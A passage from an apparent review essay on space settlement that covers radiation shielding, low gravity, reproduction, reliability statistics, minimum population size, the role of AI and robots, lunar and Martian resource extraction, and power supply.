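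A thin shield can increase the radiation dose, because cosmic rays produce showers of secondary particles when they hit it. In the published model that Turyshev uses, 28 grams of cover per square centimetre raises the yearly dose to 295 millisieverts. Ten times as much cover lowers it to 81, and 840 grams lowers it to 2.9. Turyshev chose a target of 10 millisieverts a year, which takes about 629 grams per square centimetre (6.3 tonnes per square metre), or roughly four metres of loose regolith. A settlement of 1,000 residents with 25 square metres of protected floor each would need 157,000 tonnes, and machines placing 100 tonnes a day would take 4.3 years to pile it up.

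The target is a design choice, not a safety standard. Existing limits are for selected adults at work, and nobody has established a safe dose for someone exposed from conception to old age. Even residents living under the 840-gram shield could spend only about 272 hours a year outside, or 45 minutes a day, and still meet the target. A full-time outdoor job would take 2,000 hours a year, so robots would have to do most of the outdoor work. The shielding depths for Mars do not apply to the Moon, where the radiation and soil are different.

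### Low gravity and rotating habitats

Shielding cannot make up for low gravity, which is 38 per cent of Earth's on Mars and 17 per cent on the Moon. Weightlessness clearly harms adults. In one group of 17 astronauts, nine had not fully regained their shinbone density a year after returning to Earth. In another group of 11, six developed stagnant or backward blood flow in a neck vein, and one had a clot.

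Much less is known about partial gravity, and the best evidence comes from mice kept in orbiting centrifuges. Turyshev gives most weight to an experiment by Tsuji and colleagues (2026), in which mice at 0.33 of Earth's gravity lost some muscle function, while mice at 0.67 kept both function and the normal mix of muscle fibres. Mars's gravity lies between the two levels, much closer to the lower one. Okamura and colleagues (2024) found that mice kept at lunar gravity for less than four weeks had almost 30 per cent less spongy bone in part of the thigh than mice on the ground.

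A rotating habitat could give residents their full Earth weight. The acceleration at its rim is ω²r, where ω is the rate of spin and r the radius, so a slower spin needs a larger radius to produce the same acceleration. Matching Earth gravity requires a radius of 56 metres at four turns a minute, 224 metres at two and 894 metres at one. Turyshev thinks two to four turns a minute is a reasonable range for experiments with residents. There is little evidence from human trials, though in one, four aviators spent twelve days in a room turning ten times a minute.

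A rotating steel cylinder with a radius of 224 metres and a length of 500 metres would weigh more than 600,000 tonnes, mainly because it has to hold in the air, but two 100-tonne modules could circle each other at the same radius on supports weighing under two tonnes, before joints and safety margins. A centrifuge on the surface of Mars could also work, though at two turns a minute its floor would have to tilt by 68 degrees. None of these designs has been built. A short daily spin may not be enough, since half an hour a day only partly protected volunteers in a 60-day bed-rest study.

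### Pregnancy and growth

No data exist on human pregnancy, birth or childhood in space. Researchers have tested separate stages of reproduction in animals. Mouse embryos on the space station grew from two cells to the stage just before they implant in the womb. Freeze-dried mouse sperm stored there for almost six years produced offspring after fertilisation on Earth. Pregnant rats have spent part of their gestation in space and given birth after landing. No experiment has followed a mammal in space from conception to fertile adulthood.

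The most worrying result comes from Hong and colleagues (2026), who bred female mice five days after they returned from 42 days in orbit. The mothers conceived almost normally, but their daughters had fewer litters and fewer pups over nine months, and the next generation had a reduced reserve of eggs. Turyshev cautions that radiation, weightlessness, the stress of launch and landing, or the mothers' own health could each be responsible. If weightlessness was the cause, the harm might be smaller on Mars or absent in a rotating habitat.

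Settling the question would take large experiments. Turyshev calculates that showing two groups of animals are equivalent to within half a standard deviation requires at least 69 independent animals in each. Testing both sexes at six levels of gravity would bring the total to at least 828, before allowing for similarities between littermates. Evidence from human births would accumulate slowly. If 300 babies were born without a particular defect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, and a settlement of 1,000 people with about 13 births a year would take more than two decades to reach 300. An artificial womb would not avoid the problem, because the fetus would develop in the same gravity. Adults can accept such risks for themselves, but they cannot consent for children who will spend their whole lives there.

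### Why a ten-year trial cannot prove a century of safety

Suppose the aim is a 99 per cent chance that a habitat goes 100 years without a catastrophic failure. If failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of lasting T years is e^(−λT). The rate must then be no more than −ln(0.99)/100 per year, or about one failure in 10,000 years.

Showing from experience alone that habitats fail at a rate λ of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 habitat-years without a failure, or 3,000 equivalent and independent habitats running for ten years each. The chance of no failures over E habitat-years is e^(−λE). Ruling out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence requires that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so λE must be at least about 3. One habitat that runs for ten years without failing rules out only rates above about 0.3 a year, so its design could still fail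 every four years on average.

Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft have the same difficulty. They work out how a system could fail, test the parts and the repairs, and combine the results, rather than wait for a billion failure-free flying hours. Turyshev proposes the same method for habitats, using the example of two machines, either of which can do an essential job alone. If each breaks down once in ten years on average and takes a week to repair, both will be out of action at once about 3.8 times in 10,000 years. If losing both were fatal, this risk alone would be nearly four times the limit. Cutting the repair time to one day lowers the rate to about 0.55 times in 10,000 years.

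Robots and AI could therefore make a habitat much safer by repairing it faster, if the right spare is in stock. But the calculation assumes that the two machines fail independently, and a software error or contaminated water supply could stop both at once.

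## How many people and skills does an isolated settlement need, and how many can AI replace?

Turyshev chose 1,000 residents as a round number for calculating supplies, not as an estimate of how many people a settlement needs. Published estimates range from 22 people to a billion, mostly because researchers have asked different questions. A settlement can have too few people to avoid inbreeding, to do all the work, or to maintain every necessary skill. AI and robots might help with the work and the skills, but they can't add to the settlers' genetic diversity.

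### Inbreeding

Geneticists measure inbreeding with a coefficient, F, which is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene both descend from one copy in a shared ancestor. F is 25 per cent for the child of a brother and sister, and 6.25 per cent for the child of first cousins. The higher F is, the more often children inherit two faulty copies of the same gene. *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) treats 5 per cent as the level at which harm begins.

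Avoiding marriages between cousins only slows inbreeding, because everyone in a closed group eventually shares ancestors. The speed depends on the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an ideal population, with random mating and equal chances of leaving children, that would become inbred as fast as the real one. After G generations, the inbreeding coefficient is F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))^G. Turyshev calculates that keeping F below 5 per cent for 40 generations, roughly a thousand years, requires an Nₑ of about 390, and keeping it below 1 per cent requires 1,990. Neither level is an established safety limit.

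The headcount usually has to be larger than the effective size, because it includes children and old people, and because some adults have large families while others have none. An uneven sex ratio also lowers the effective size. With M men and W women, Nₑ = 4MW/(M + W), so 10 men and 90 women have an effective size of only 36.

Marin and Beluffi arrived at a much lower number, 98 founders. They simulated a 6,300-year voyage to the nearest star, during which nobody can join the crew. Their program goes through the voyage year by year, decides at random who dies, who pairs up and who conceives, and refuses any pairing between relatives. People may have children only between the ages of 32 and 40, and couples have to stop conceiving whenever the ship is 90 per cent full. The researchers ran 100 voyages for each founding size. About half succeeded with 50 founders, and all of them succeeded with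 98. (A hundred successes in a row still leave room for a true failure rate of about 3 per cent.)

The ship holds 500 people, and its population soon grows from 98 founders to about 450, so a settlement copying the plan would have to house and feed that many. The program's ban on inbreeding must still allow marriages between distant relatives over 6,300 years, because a person's family tree has 128 places seven generations back, and 98 founders cannot fill them without repeats. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because they leave out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants when their carriers happen to leave no children.

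In their simulations, when the average was fixed at two children per woman, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage and a crew of 14,000 after about 1,300 years. Two is too few because some girls die young and some women have no children. Turyshev calculates that if 95 per cent of children survive to reproductive age and 90 per cent of the surviving women become mothers, mothers must average 2.34 births to keep the population steady. The simulated crews that survived adjusted their births every year on instruction. Real settlers might refuse, and Turyshev warns against treating such targets as orders.

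Earlier estimates were higher. The anthropologist John Moore put the minimum at 150 to 180 people for a 200-year voyage, according to Marin's *HERITAGE* (2017). The anthropologist Cameron Smith wrote on his blog, Amphibian Adventures (2013), that an estimate of a few hundred people was "significantly too low". In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), he proposed 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of five generations, or about 150 years.

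Hein, Smith and colleagues (2020) explain in *World ships* that Smith's figure allows for genetic drift and for catastrophes on the way. He also wanted a margin, and in a talk reported in *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* he recommended 20,000 to 40,000 people, asking, "Do you want to just squeak by, with barely what you can get?" Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) quotes him as accepting 10,000, which he thought could survive "even a bad disease sweep".

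Marin and Beluffi object that Smith multiplied statistics together instead of running repeated simulations. That is a fair criticism of his precision, but their estimates differ mostly because they define success differently. Marin and Beluffi want a crew that reaches its destination without close relatives having children together, while Smith wants one that arrives with much of humanity's genetic variety and can survive losing a large share of its members on the way. Marin and Beluffi's simulation included a plague that killed 30 per cent of the crew, but it struck in year 2500, when the ship was full. They did not test an early plague, which could be fatal to a group of 98.

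A settlement that might have to rebuild the human population seems to need at least several hundred people, and several thousand would be much safer. *Mars Colonization* cites the writer Impey's estimate of at least 5,000 for long-term survival. Some of these founders could travel as frozen embryos, if someone could bear and raise the children.

The lowest published minimum is 22 people, a figure that isn't based on genetics. In *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling*, Arguello, Hammer and colleagues (2023) simulated a Martian mining colony week by week for 28 years, with settlers of four personality types who cooperate, quarrel and suffer accidents. They called a colony stable if it kept at least 10 people or recovered to 10 within a year and a half. A colony that started with 22 people met this standard, but colonies of 26 and 38 failed, so with only five runs the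 result at 22 may well have been luck. The simulated colony also receives food from Earth and up to four newcomers every 78 weeks, so it represents a supplied outpost rather than an isolated settlement.

### Enough hours in the year

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, asked instead how many people it takes to do all the work. He listed some thirty activities, from mining to raising babies, and estimated how many hours a year each would take a person living alone. People who live together can share an oxygen plant or a furnace, so each person works fewer hours. To account for this, he divided the hours for each activity by nᵃ, where n is the number of settlers and a measures how easily they can share the work.

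For air supply, a is 0.7, so in a group of 100 each person spends only a twenty-fifth of the time a lone settler would. For farming it is 0.3, because more people need more food, and the time per person falls only to a quarter. Sport and entertainment don't get any quicker with company. Adding up Salotti's tables gives these hours per person in a Martian year, which lasts 687 Earth days:

| Settlers | Farming, life support, energy, industry and building | Child care, health, meals, teaching and other social activities | Total |
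|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,872 | 8,820 | 58,692 |
| 10 | 13,478 | 4,936 | 18,414 |
| 50 | 5,516 | 3,627 | 9,142 |
| 110 | 3,588 | 3,192 | 6,780 |
| 250 | 2,307 | 2,835 | 5,142 |

A Martian year has 16,487 hours, so a lone settler would need more than three Martian years to do one year's work. A group is large enough when the hours of work required per person fall below the hours each person has available, which Salotti says happens at 110 people.

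His tables do not give that result. He sets aside 41.7 per cent of the time for sleeping, eating and washing, which leaves 58.3 per cent. He then removes a quarter of that because children and old people do less, which should leave 43.75 per cent, or 7,213 hours. Instead, in what looks like a slip, he takes three quarters of the 41.7 per cent and gets 31.25 per cent, or 5,152 hours. The settlement needs about 250 people if 5,152 hours are available, but 93 are enough with 7,213.

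Each of the 93 people would be busy for 14 hours a day, every day, including cooking, child care and sport, compared with ten hours for each of the 250. A planner who wanted the settlers to stay healthy might prefer the larger number, even though it comes from a mistake.

The estimates are also very uncertain. Salotti estimates that a lone settler would need 5,640 hours for metal production, plus or minus 3,800. If sharing saves less time in energy and industry than he expects (a sharing parameter of 0.45 instead of 0.6, which is within his stated range), the minimum number of settlers rises from 93 to 217.

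Salotti limited the settlers' workload by assuming a simple way of life. They live under one dome, grow food in glass greenhouses without lamps and filter their water naturally. They might accept lives three to five years shorter in exchange for windows that let in some radiation. Salotti assumes they can make their own solar cells and spacesuits without computers or robots, but admits this would be difficult. Salotti also treats everyone's working hours as interchangeable, so an hour of a farmer's time can count as an hour of surgery.

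### Enough specialists

A settlement of a hundred people could have enough working hours for all its jobs and still have nobody who can remove an appendix. Turyshev lists obstetrics, paediatrics, infection control, dentistry, surgery, chronic care and rehabilitation among the medical services a resident population needs. Some jobs also need someone on duty at all times, and Turyshev calculates that each such post requires 4.87 full-time workers, allowing for leave, training and absence. Five posts, say two in the hospital, two in the power station and one monitoring the air supply, would require about 24 people, or more than a quarter of the working population of a settlement of 110.

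Each workplace depends on trades outside it. The blood analyser on the International Space Station needs an access code, regular software updates and refrigerated cartridges that expire after six months. To keep one running, a hospital would need people who could make the chemicals and maintain the cold store and software. A machine shop can cut a shaft, but making bearings, seals, motors and sensors takes other processes, and someone has to keep the measuring instruments accurate. A power station needs people who understand its cooling, electrical equipment and fuel or solar cells.

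Suppose each essential trade has two practitioners, in case one dies, and one apprentice. If three quarters of settlers can work, 110 settlers can cover 27 trades and 1,000 can cover 250. Even 250 could be too few for a society that makes its own medicines and electronics, though people in a small settlement would combine trades that are separate on Earth.

Keeping a trade alive also takes a steady supply of young people. Turyshev considers a population of 1,000 in which births fall by a quarter for five years and then recover. The total drops by only 1.7 per cent at first, but twenty years later a quarter fewer people reach the age of 20. A settlement with one apprentice per trade would then have none for some trades, and it couldn't recruit from elsewhere as employers in a large country could.

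The science fiction writer Charles Stross made the best-known case for a very large number. In a 2010 post quoted by Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he estimated that maintaining today's technology takes at least 100 million people. He thought civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, and noted that even a niche with 500 experts has to train 20 new ones a year. His upper limit was a billion, according to Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010), because that covers the main industrial regions that already maintain this technology. Both limits are guesses. Settlers could do without airliners, but they would need some equipment that most people on Earth never do, such as pressure suits.

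Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, connected Stross's question with research on how isolated societies lose technology. According to this research, people copy difficult skills imperfectly, and a small group has too few learners to make up for each generation's mistakes. Farrell cautioned that the argument seemed to rest more on modelling than on evidence. If the argument is right, a settlement could start with every skill it needs and lose some within a few generations.

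Estimates of the population needed for an industrial Mars cluster around a million. Musk put the minimum for a self-sustaining city at a million people, according to Fortune (2017). *How To Industrialize Mars* (Handmer, 2018) concludes that it would take more than a million, since the city would have to make its own computers and rockets. Handmer notes that Cuba, with 11 million people and a mild climate, still imports or recycles practically all its advanced industrial products. But Cuba may import them because that is cheaper than making them, rather than because it has too few people. Handmer expects that cheap imports, which have driven some medium-sized countries out of manufacturing, would not do the same on Mars.

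Before it reached a million people, the city would go through what Handmer calls a dangerous decade or three, when it would be too small to support itself and too large to evacuate. He thinks shortening this period requires both bringing in more people and raising what each person can produce, and that each has to contribute a factor of between a thousand and a million. The Space Review describes the same task as shrinking worldwide industry into a compact package that far fewer people can run.

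### What AI could replace

*Plan for Building a 1000 Person Martian Colony* (2021) predicts that robots will do the maintenance and that "a handful" of people will do "the odd repair" on the robots. This would work only if machines could replace both specialists' knowledge and their manual work.

AI systems in late 2026 are already strong at the parts of a job that consist of reading, calculating, advising and writing software. They would help a small settlement most with skills its people rarely practice. A disease that strikes one person in a thousand each year would appear about once in nine years among 110 settlers. Their doctor could easily forget how to treat it, but an AI system would not. AI could also teach an apprentice after the last human expert had died, which would solve part of the Tasmania problem.

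This help would become more valuable if the settlement lost contact with Earth. Turyshev argues that if a settlement relies on experts or software checks on Earth, it should count them as imports. AI running on site could replace many of those experts, as long as the settlers could also replace the chips it runs on. But advice can't replace a missing drug or set a broken leg, and it can't fully train a surgeon, who learns partly by operating.

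The evidence on skilled manual work is weaker. Turyshev's October 2026 review describes several working robots with narrow jobs:

- Dextre, a robot outside the International Space Station, exchanges batteries and electrical units of about 100 kilograms, but operators on the ground control it.
- Three robots on Earth assembled a structure about a metre across from identical parts, in roughly 100 hours of operation spread over several weeks.
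- The Mission Extension Vehicles dock with ageing satellites and push them with their own thrusters, which prolongs the satellites' lives without repairing them.
- NASA cancelled OSAM-1, a mission to service a satellite that nobody had designed for servicing, after problems with its cost, schedule and technology.

Robots do best when engineers have designed the job around them, with identical parts, handles to grip and fasteners that can't float away. Turyshev therefore expects specialised machines to be more efficient than humanoids at repetitive assembly. A settlement could build most of its equipment to suit robots. Unplanned repairs, such as fixing a cracked pipe behind a wall, would be harder for them, and those are the jobs for which a settlement most needs a skilled technician. Turyshev found no demonstration of a group of robots in orbit maintaining one another, though robots already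 have some of the necessary skills.

Supervising the robots also takes time. If each of 100 robots needs half an hour of human attention a day, the total is 50 hours a day, or the work of about ten people each working Turyshev's 1,800 hours a year. If each robot needs only five minutes, fewer than two people could do it. The "handful" in the Martian colony plan is therefore possible, but only if the robots rarely get stuck.

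Salotti's calculation shows how much this could lower the minimum population. Suppose robots take over half the work in the table's first column, and the settlers spend 12 minutes supervising, repairing and replacing robots for each hour of work saved. With 7,213 hours available per person, the minimum falls from 93 people to 45. If the robots do four fifths of the work and take up only six minutes of the settlers' time per hour saved, it falls to 18. If they do half the work but take up 48 minutes, it falls only to 80, and if they take up a full hour, it stays at 93.

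The time people would spend making and maintaining robots is the hardest number to estimate. Salotti left out computers and robots partly because he did not know whether they would save more time than they took up. He assumes modern tools last about ten years. Settlers would only have to maintain imported robots at first, but once the robots started to wear out, the settlers would also need factories for motors, sensors and electronics, which are not in Salotti's tables. Making and maintaining robots could then take more than an hour of work for every hour saved, and the settlement would be better off with simpler tools. Automation is therefore more likely to help a refuge that has to last ten years than a settlement that has to last forever.

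Even perfect robots would not remove the work in the table's second column unless the settlers also let machines raise their children, nurse their sick and hold their meetings. That work is already almost half the total at 110 people. If 18 or 45 people could do all the necessary work, a group of that size would still not be safe, because it would be too small to avoid inbreeding for long.

Replacing specialists with AI also creates a new weakness. One software fault could disable an AI system that does the jobs of 27 human experts, who are unlikely to all fall ill on the same day. Shared faults also cancel most of the benefit of faster repairs. In Turyshev's example of two robots, cutting repair time from two days to six hours reduces the risk of losing both by a factor of eight. If a shared fault stops both robots once in a thousand years on average, the faster repairs reduce that risk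 by a factor of only 1.36.

A settlement would therefore need some people who could run the air, water and power systems without AI, and they would need practice. Turyshev proposes a test for a settlement's medical laboratory that would also suit other essential services. Testers would cut off software updates from Earth and make the cold store fail. The staff would have to replace a sensor or a batch of cartridges and still get the right results on real samples.

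## What can robots extract and build on the Moon and Mars?

Shipping the 157,000-tonne radiation cover for 1,000 Mars settlers from Earth would take 1,570 deliveries of 100 tonnes each, so robots would have to dig up the material on site. Engineers call this in-situ resource use, a term that also covers making water, oxygen, fuel, metals and building material from local soil, ice and air. Some of these tasks take far more energy than others. Moving a kilogram of loose soil takes less than a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour, while extracting a kilogram of oxygen from lunar ore takes about 24 kilowatt-hours.

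### Digging and paving

A digging machine weighs a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, so pushing its scoop into the ground can easily lift the machine instead. NASA's prototype excavator, RASSOR, has bucket drums that turn in opposite directions, so their forces largely cancel out. It has a mass of 67 kilograms and uses 0.761 watt-hours for each kilogram of regolith it delivers, according to Turyshev. At that rate, moving the entire 157,000 tonnes would take about 120 megawatt-hours, or about six hours of electricity use by a settlement of 1,000 people that made its own equipment.

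Speed and wear are bigger problems than energy. Another group's bucket-drum machine dug about 778 kilograms an hour in short tests on Earth. The group estimated that the full cycle, including a 10-metre haul, would move 172 kilograms an hour. A settlement would need 48 such machines working 12 hours a day to finish the cover in 4.3 years, and more if they had to carry the soil further. Neither group has shown that its machine can keep working for years.

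Dust will shorten the machines' lives. Turyshev calculates that a lunar grain one micrometre in radius can stick to a surface with a force more than 100,000 times its weight, so it will not simply fall off a seal or a solar panel. NASA has tested a shield on the Moon that removes dust with electric fields, but not yet over long periods of use.

The same excavators could grade roads and build banks of soil. Paving takes much more energy because robots have to melt or bake the soil until it holds together. Researchers have used a laser to melt imitation regolith into interlocking slabs about 25 centimetres across. Small samples withstood an average of 94 megapascals, stronger than ordinary concrete, but the standard deviation was 56, so some were much weaker. The slabs' resistance to sudden heating, which matters under a rocket, is still unproven.

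Turyshev estimates that melting 140 tonnes of soil into a landing pad of 1,000 square metres, 5 centimetres thick, would take 176 megawatt-hours if 30 per cent of the energy reached the soil. That is about 1,650 times the energy needed to dig the same mass. A 100-kilowatt supply available half the time would need 147 days to melt the pad. The first cargo ship would have to land on bare ground, well away from the future base, because no pad would exist yet.

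### Water and oxygen

Robots would get water from icy soil by heating it and catching the vapour. If the soil is 5 per cent ice and they recover 80 per cent of that ice, each kilogram of water takes 25 kilograms of soil and 3.2 kilowatt-hours. At 1 per cent ice, it takes 125 kilograms of soil and 9.9 kilowatt-hours, because most of the heat goes into warming the soil. Digging up the soil and purifying and storing the water would take more energy.

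Nobody knows how rich the Moon's ice deposits are. The American LCROSS mission detected water in the debris thrown up by an impact, but measurements at one site are weak evidence about other sites. China planned to send its Chang'e-7 probe in 2026 to look for ice, but the China Manned Space Agency said in August that the probe did not meet launch conditions (蔺, 2026, *China's Chang'e-7 launch will not proceed in planned window this year*). The launch has slipped to 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *China delays ambitious Chang'e 7 mission to find water on the moon*).

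Oxygen is easier to find, since it makes up about 45 per cent of lunar regolith by weight, but minerals hold it in strong chemical bonds. Leger, Ghaffari-Tabrizi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling energy requirements for oxygen production on the Moon*, count more than 20 possible ways to extract it. They modelled one of the most mature, which uses ilmenite, an oxide of iron and titanium. Machines concentrate the ilmenite, heat it to about 900°C and pass hydrogen over it:

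FeTiO₃ + H₂ → Fe + TiO₂ + H₂O

An electric current then splits the water into oxygen, which the plant cools to a liquid, and hydrogen, which goes back to the furnace. From digging to storage, the process takes 24.3 ± 5.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of liquid oxygen if the soil contains 10 per cent ilmenite. The furnace uses about 55 per cent of the energy and splitting the water about 38 per cent. With less ilmenite, the furnace wastes more heat on soil that doesn't react.

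This method would work best on the titanium-rich plains near the equator, while the ice is probably at the poles. *Physicochemical properties of lunar regolith simulant for in situ oxygen production* (2026) reports that ilmenite yielded 1.10 per cent of its weight as oxygen in experiments, but imitation south-pole soil yielded only 0.01 per cent. At that yield, a polar base would have to heat 10 tonnes of soil to get one kilogram of oxygen, so it would need ice or a different process.

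Several other processes get oxygen from a wider range of minerals:

- Carbon from methane can strip oxygen from hot soil. *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024) reports that the American company ORBITEC extracted up to 28 per cent of the soil's weight as oxygen, with equipment able to make a tonne a year. That is enough for about three people without recycling.
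- An electric current can split molten soil directly into oxygen and metals. NASA's Kennedy Space Center and the Houston company Lunar Resources have done this with imitation soil at what Niles-Carnes (2025), in *NASA Kennedy Breathes Life into Moon Soil Testing*, calls "a commercial scale".
- Concentrated sunlight can break minerals down with heat alone. In an experiment that Space Settlement Progress' *Extraction of oxygen from lunar regolith using solar pyrolysis* (2026) describes, a 3.38-gram pellet at about 1,800°C released 35 milligrams of oxygen. The yield was 31 milligrams per kilowatt-hour, so a kilogram would take more than 30,000 kilowatt-hours of solar heat. A larger furnace should waste less, but it has a long way to go.

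On Mars, robots can make oxygen from the air, which is mostly carbon dioxide. The MOXIE instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover did this 16 times by splitting the gas with electricity, according to JPL's *NASA's Oxygen-Generating Experiment MOXIE Completes Mars Mission* (2023). This remains the best demonstration of resource extraction on another planet. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover wraps up MOXIE oxygen-making experiment* gives the total output as 122 grams, at least 98 per cent pure, with a peak of 12 grams an hour. One adult would breathe 122 grams of oxygen in about three and a half hours.

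A thousand residents breathe 35 kilograms of oxygen an hour, about 2,900 times MOXIE's peak output. A settlement would need that much capacity only if its recycling failed completely. If recycling recovered 98 per cent of the oxygen, the settlement would need to produce 0.7 kilograms an hour, about 58 times MOXIE's peak. Scaling up that far looks feasible, but the plant would have to run for years. Rockets need much more oxygen than residents do, since oxygen makes up about 80 per cent or more of the weight of most propellants.

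### Metals, glass and solar cells

Iron is the easiest metal to make from lunar soil. The ilmenite process leaves about 3.5 kilograms of iron for every kilogram of oxygen it produces, but the iron is mixed with titanium dioxide and unreacted soil. In experiments for the European Space Agency, molten salt at 950°C turned simulated lunar soil into oxygen and a mixture of metals. The agency still had to work out which alloys would be useful and whether they needed refining. Beams and bearings need metal of known composition. To produce it, settlers would at first have to import electrodes, furnace linings, additives and measuring standards.

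Energy estimates for metal goods are rough. Smelting aluminium on Earth takes about 13.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, excluding mining, refining the ore and shaping the metal. Turyshev assumes 30 kilowatt-hours per kilogram for processing a settlement's replacement equipment and tests values from 10 to 100. Making glass involves melting, so it takes at least as much heat as paving, but windows and fibres also need controlled ingredients and careful cooling. Astronauts have printed metal samples on the International Space Station using metal from Earth, which tests shaping parts but not extracting the metal.

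Current work on making solar cells from regolith starts with splitting molten soil, which yields silicon, oxygen and iron. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, promotes this silicon as a material for solar panels. A post on the blog Leading So People Will Follow, *Moon Dust Oxygen is a Thermodynamic Suicide Mission*, objects that the silicon would be too impure and that factories making silicon wafers have to be free of dust. Solar cells tolerate more impurity than computer chips, so the post's comparison with a chip factory is too strict. But making silicon is only one step towards a working panel, and Turyshev says that making a complete power plant locally is unproved. Settlers could begin by making frames and supports for imported cells.

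Locally made solar cells could be useful even if they were inefficient, because the Moon has plenty of room for larger arrays. At about Earth's distance from the Sun, cells that convert 30 per cent of the light need about 24,500 square metres to produce 10 megawatts in full sun. Cells that convert 10 per cent need about 73,500 square metres, a square about 270 metres on each side. The larger array also needs more wiring, supports and cleaning.

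### Pressure-tight structures

Four metres of soil over a habitat on Mars would press down with about 23 kilopascals, less than a quarter of the pressure of Earth-like air inside. The air would lift the roof unless a strong, airtight shell held it in. Slabs of melted soil are unsuitable for the shell because nobody has shown that they can withstand stretching or hold air.

The shell is the lightest part of the building. Turyshev allows 4 tonnes of pressure modules and framing per resident, so the shells for 1,000 people would weigh less than 3 per cent as much as the soil on top. Importing the shells and digging the soil locally would avoid shipping most of the mass, without having to make airtight walls on Mars.

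Robots could still assemble the frames and other large structures. In NASA's ARMADAS project, three robots built a metre-sized structure from identical parts. Turyshev imagines using a similar method to build a radiator with 4,000 panels. Four robots that worked 60 per cent of the time and took two hours per panel would finish in 139 days, though ARMADAS has not demonstrated that performance.

A structure that holds air needs much more reliable joints than a frame does. If it has 4,000 essential joints and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hidden critical defect, the chance of at least one such defect is 33 per cent. Reducing that to 1 per cent requires a defect rate of about 1 in 400,000. In reduced-gravity vacuum tests, 69 of 70 attempted laser welds succeeded, an encouraging result, but 70 welds are far too few to establish such a rate. Builders would need to inspect the joints thoroughly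 and divide the structure into sections they could seal off when a joint failed.

### Why Mars needs more autonomous robots

A person controlling a robot arm from far away sees its movements after a delay, so quick corrections arrive too late and can make it swing further. Turyshev suggests that the round-trip delay should take up no more than an eighth of each back-and-forth movement. A signal takes about 2.56 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so each movement should last at least 20 seconds. People on Earth could operate a lunar digger at that pace, as long as the machine limited its own force and avoided collisions without waiting for their commands.

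Mars is hundreds of times further away than the Moon. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach a rover there, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, though the time varies as the planets move. Under Turyshev's rule, a 40-minute round trip would make each movement last more than five hours. Operators can therefore send only plans, and the robot has to handle whatever happens while it carries them out.

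If a robot on Mars works for an hour before it needs help, and someone on Earth answers immediately, it will still spend 40 per cent of its time waiting for signals to travel between the planets. To cut that to 5 per cent, it would have to work for nearly 13 hours between requests for help. Settlers living nearby could answer without this delay, but robots would have to prepare the habitat before the settlers arrived.

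AI has begun to take over some of the planning. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Anthropic's Claude to choose a route for the Perseverance rover through a field of rocks. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that these were the first drives on another world planned by AI. The AI worked from orbital images, while the rover chose its exact path on the ground, according to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Particle.news' *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drives on Mars, NASA Confirms* reports that engineers first checked the commands in a simulation of the rover that tracked more than 500,000 variables.

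Claude planned on Earth, so it saved human route planners work but did not remove the signal delay. A construction robot would need similar judgement on board, and the skill to handle loose soil, jammed tools and parts that don't fit. Researchers have tested an AI-trained flight controller on a free-flying robot aboard the International Space Station. A commercial servicing spacecraft with robotic capabilities launched in July 2026, but Turyshev's October review describes it only as having reached orbit, not as having made any autonomous repair. None of these demonstrations involved digging or building.

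### Power

NASA earlier wanted a surface reactor that would weigh less than 6 tonnes and produce 40 kilowatts for ten years. NEI Magazine reports that the three teams designing it struggled with the weight limit, and that NASA now wants at least 100 kilowatts from no more than 15 tonnes. The new limit still allows only 150 kilograms per kilowatt. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) and NASA have agreed to develop a lunar reactor by 2030. According to BGR's *NASA Plans To Put A Nuclear Reactor On The Moon By 2030*, the White House requires at least 20 kilowatts by that date, with 100 or more as the eventual goal. The best demonstration so far is KRUSTY, a test on Earth of a kilowatt-scale reactor.

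One 100-kilowatt reactor could power a lot of early construction. In 50 days it would generate enough electricity to dig the soil for the whole radiation cover, and in 73 days enough to melt soil into the landing pad. It could also power the production of about 36 tonnes of liquid oxygen a year from good lunar ore. But it would support only about eight residents if they grew all their food under lamps.

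Turyshev's settlement of 1,000 people needs an average of 19.5 megawatts if it makes its own replacement equipment. Daily life takes 11.8 megawatts of that. Making 1,810 tonnes of equipment a year, enough to replace what wears out and grow by 1 per cent, takes the other 7.75. The total could range from 13.5 to 58.8 megawatts, depending on how long the equipment lasts and how much energy it takes to make.

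Supplying 19.5 megawatts would take about 490 reactors of 40 kilowatts or 195 of 100 kilowatts. The 195 reactors could weigh up to 2,900 tonnes, not counting spares. If each lasted ten years, the settlers would have to replace one every 19 days. A settlement would need much larger reactors, with their own cooling, repair and fuel supply.

Solar power needs no nuclear fuel, but most of the Moon has nights lasting about two weeks. Keeping a 10-megawatt load running for 336 hours would take 13,440 tonnes of batteries. Fuel cells could do it with about 1,800 tonnes of hydrogen and oxygen, plus the tanks and equipment. Mars has short nights but gets only 43 per cent as much sunlight as Earth, before dust blocks some of it.

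*From Early Concepts to Lunar Hypertelescopes* (Hadjara, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that China's thorium reactors could eventually power lunar installations. The existing experimental reactor produces 2 megawatts of heat, and the programme plans versions of up to about 100 megawatts by 2035. Turyshev's settlement would need 95.5 megawatts of heat to generate its electricity, so the largest of these would be about the right size. A version for the Moon would have to survive the launch and get rid of its waste heat without water or air.

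## Can robotic industry reproduce itself beyond Earth?

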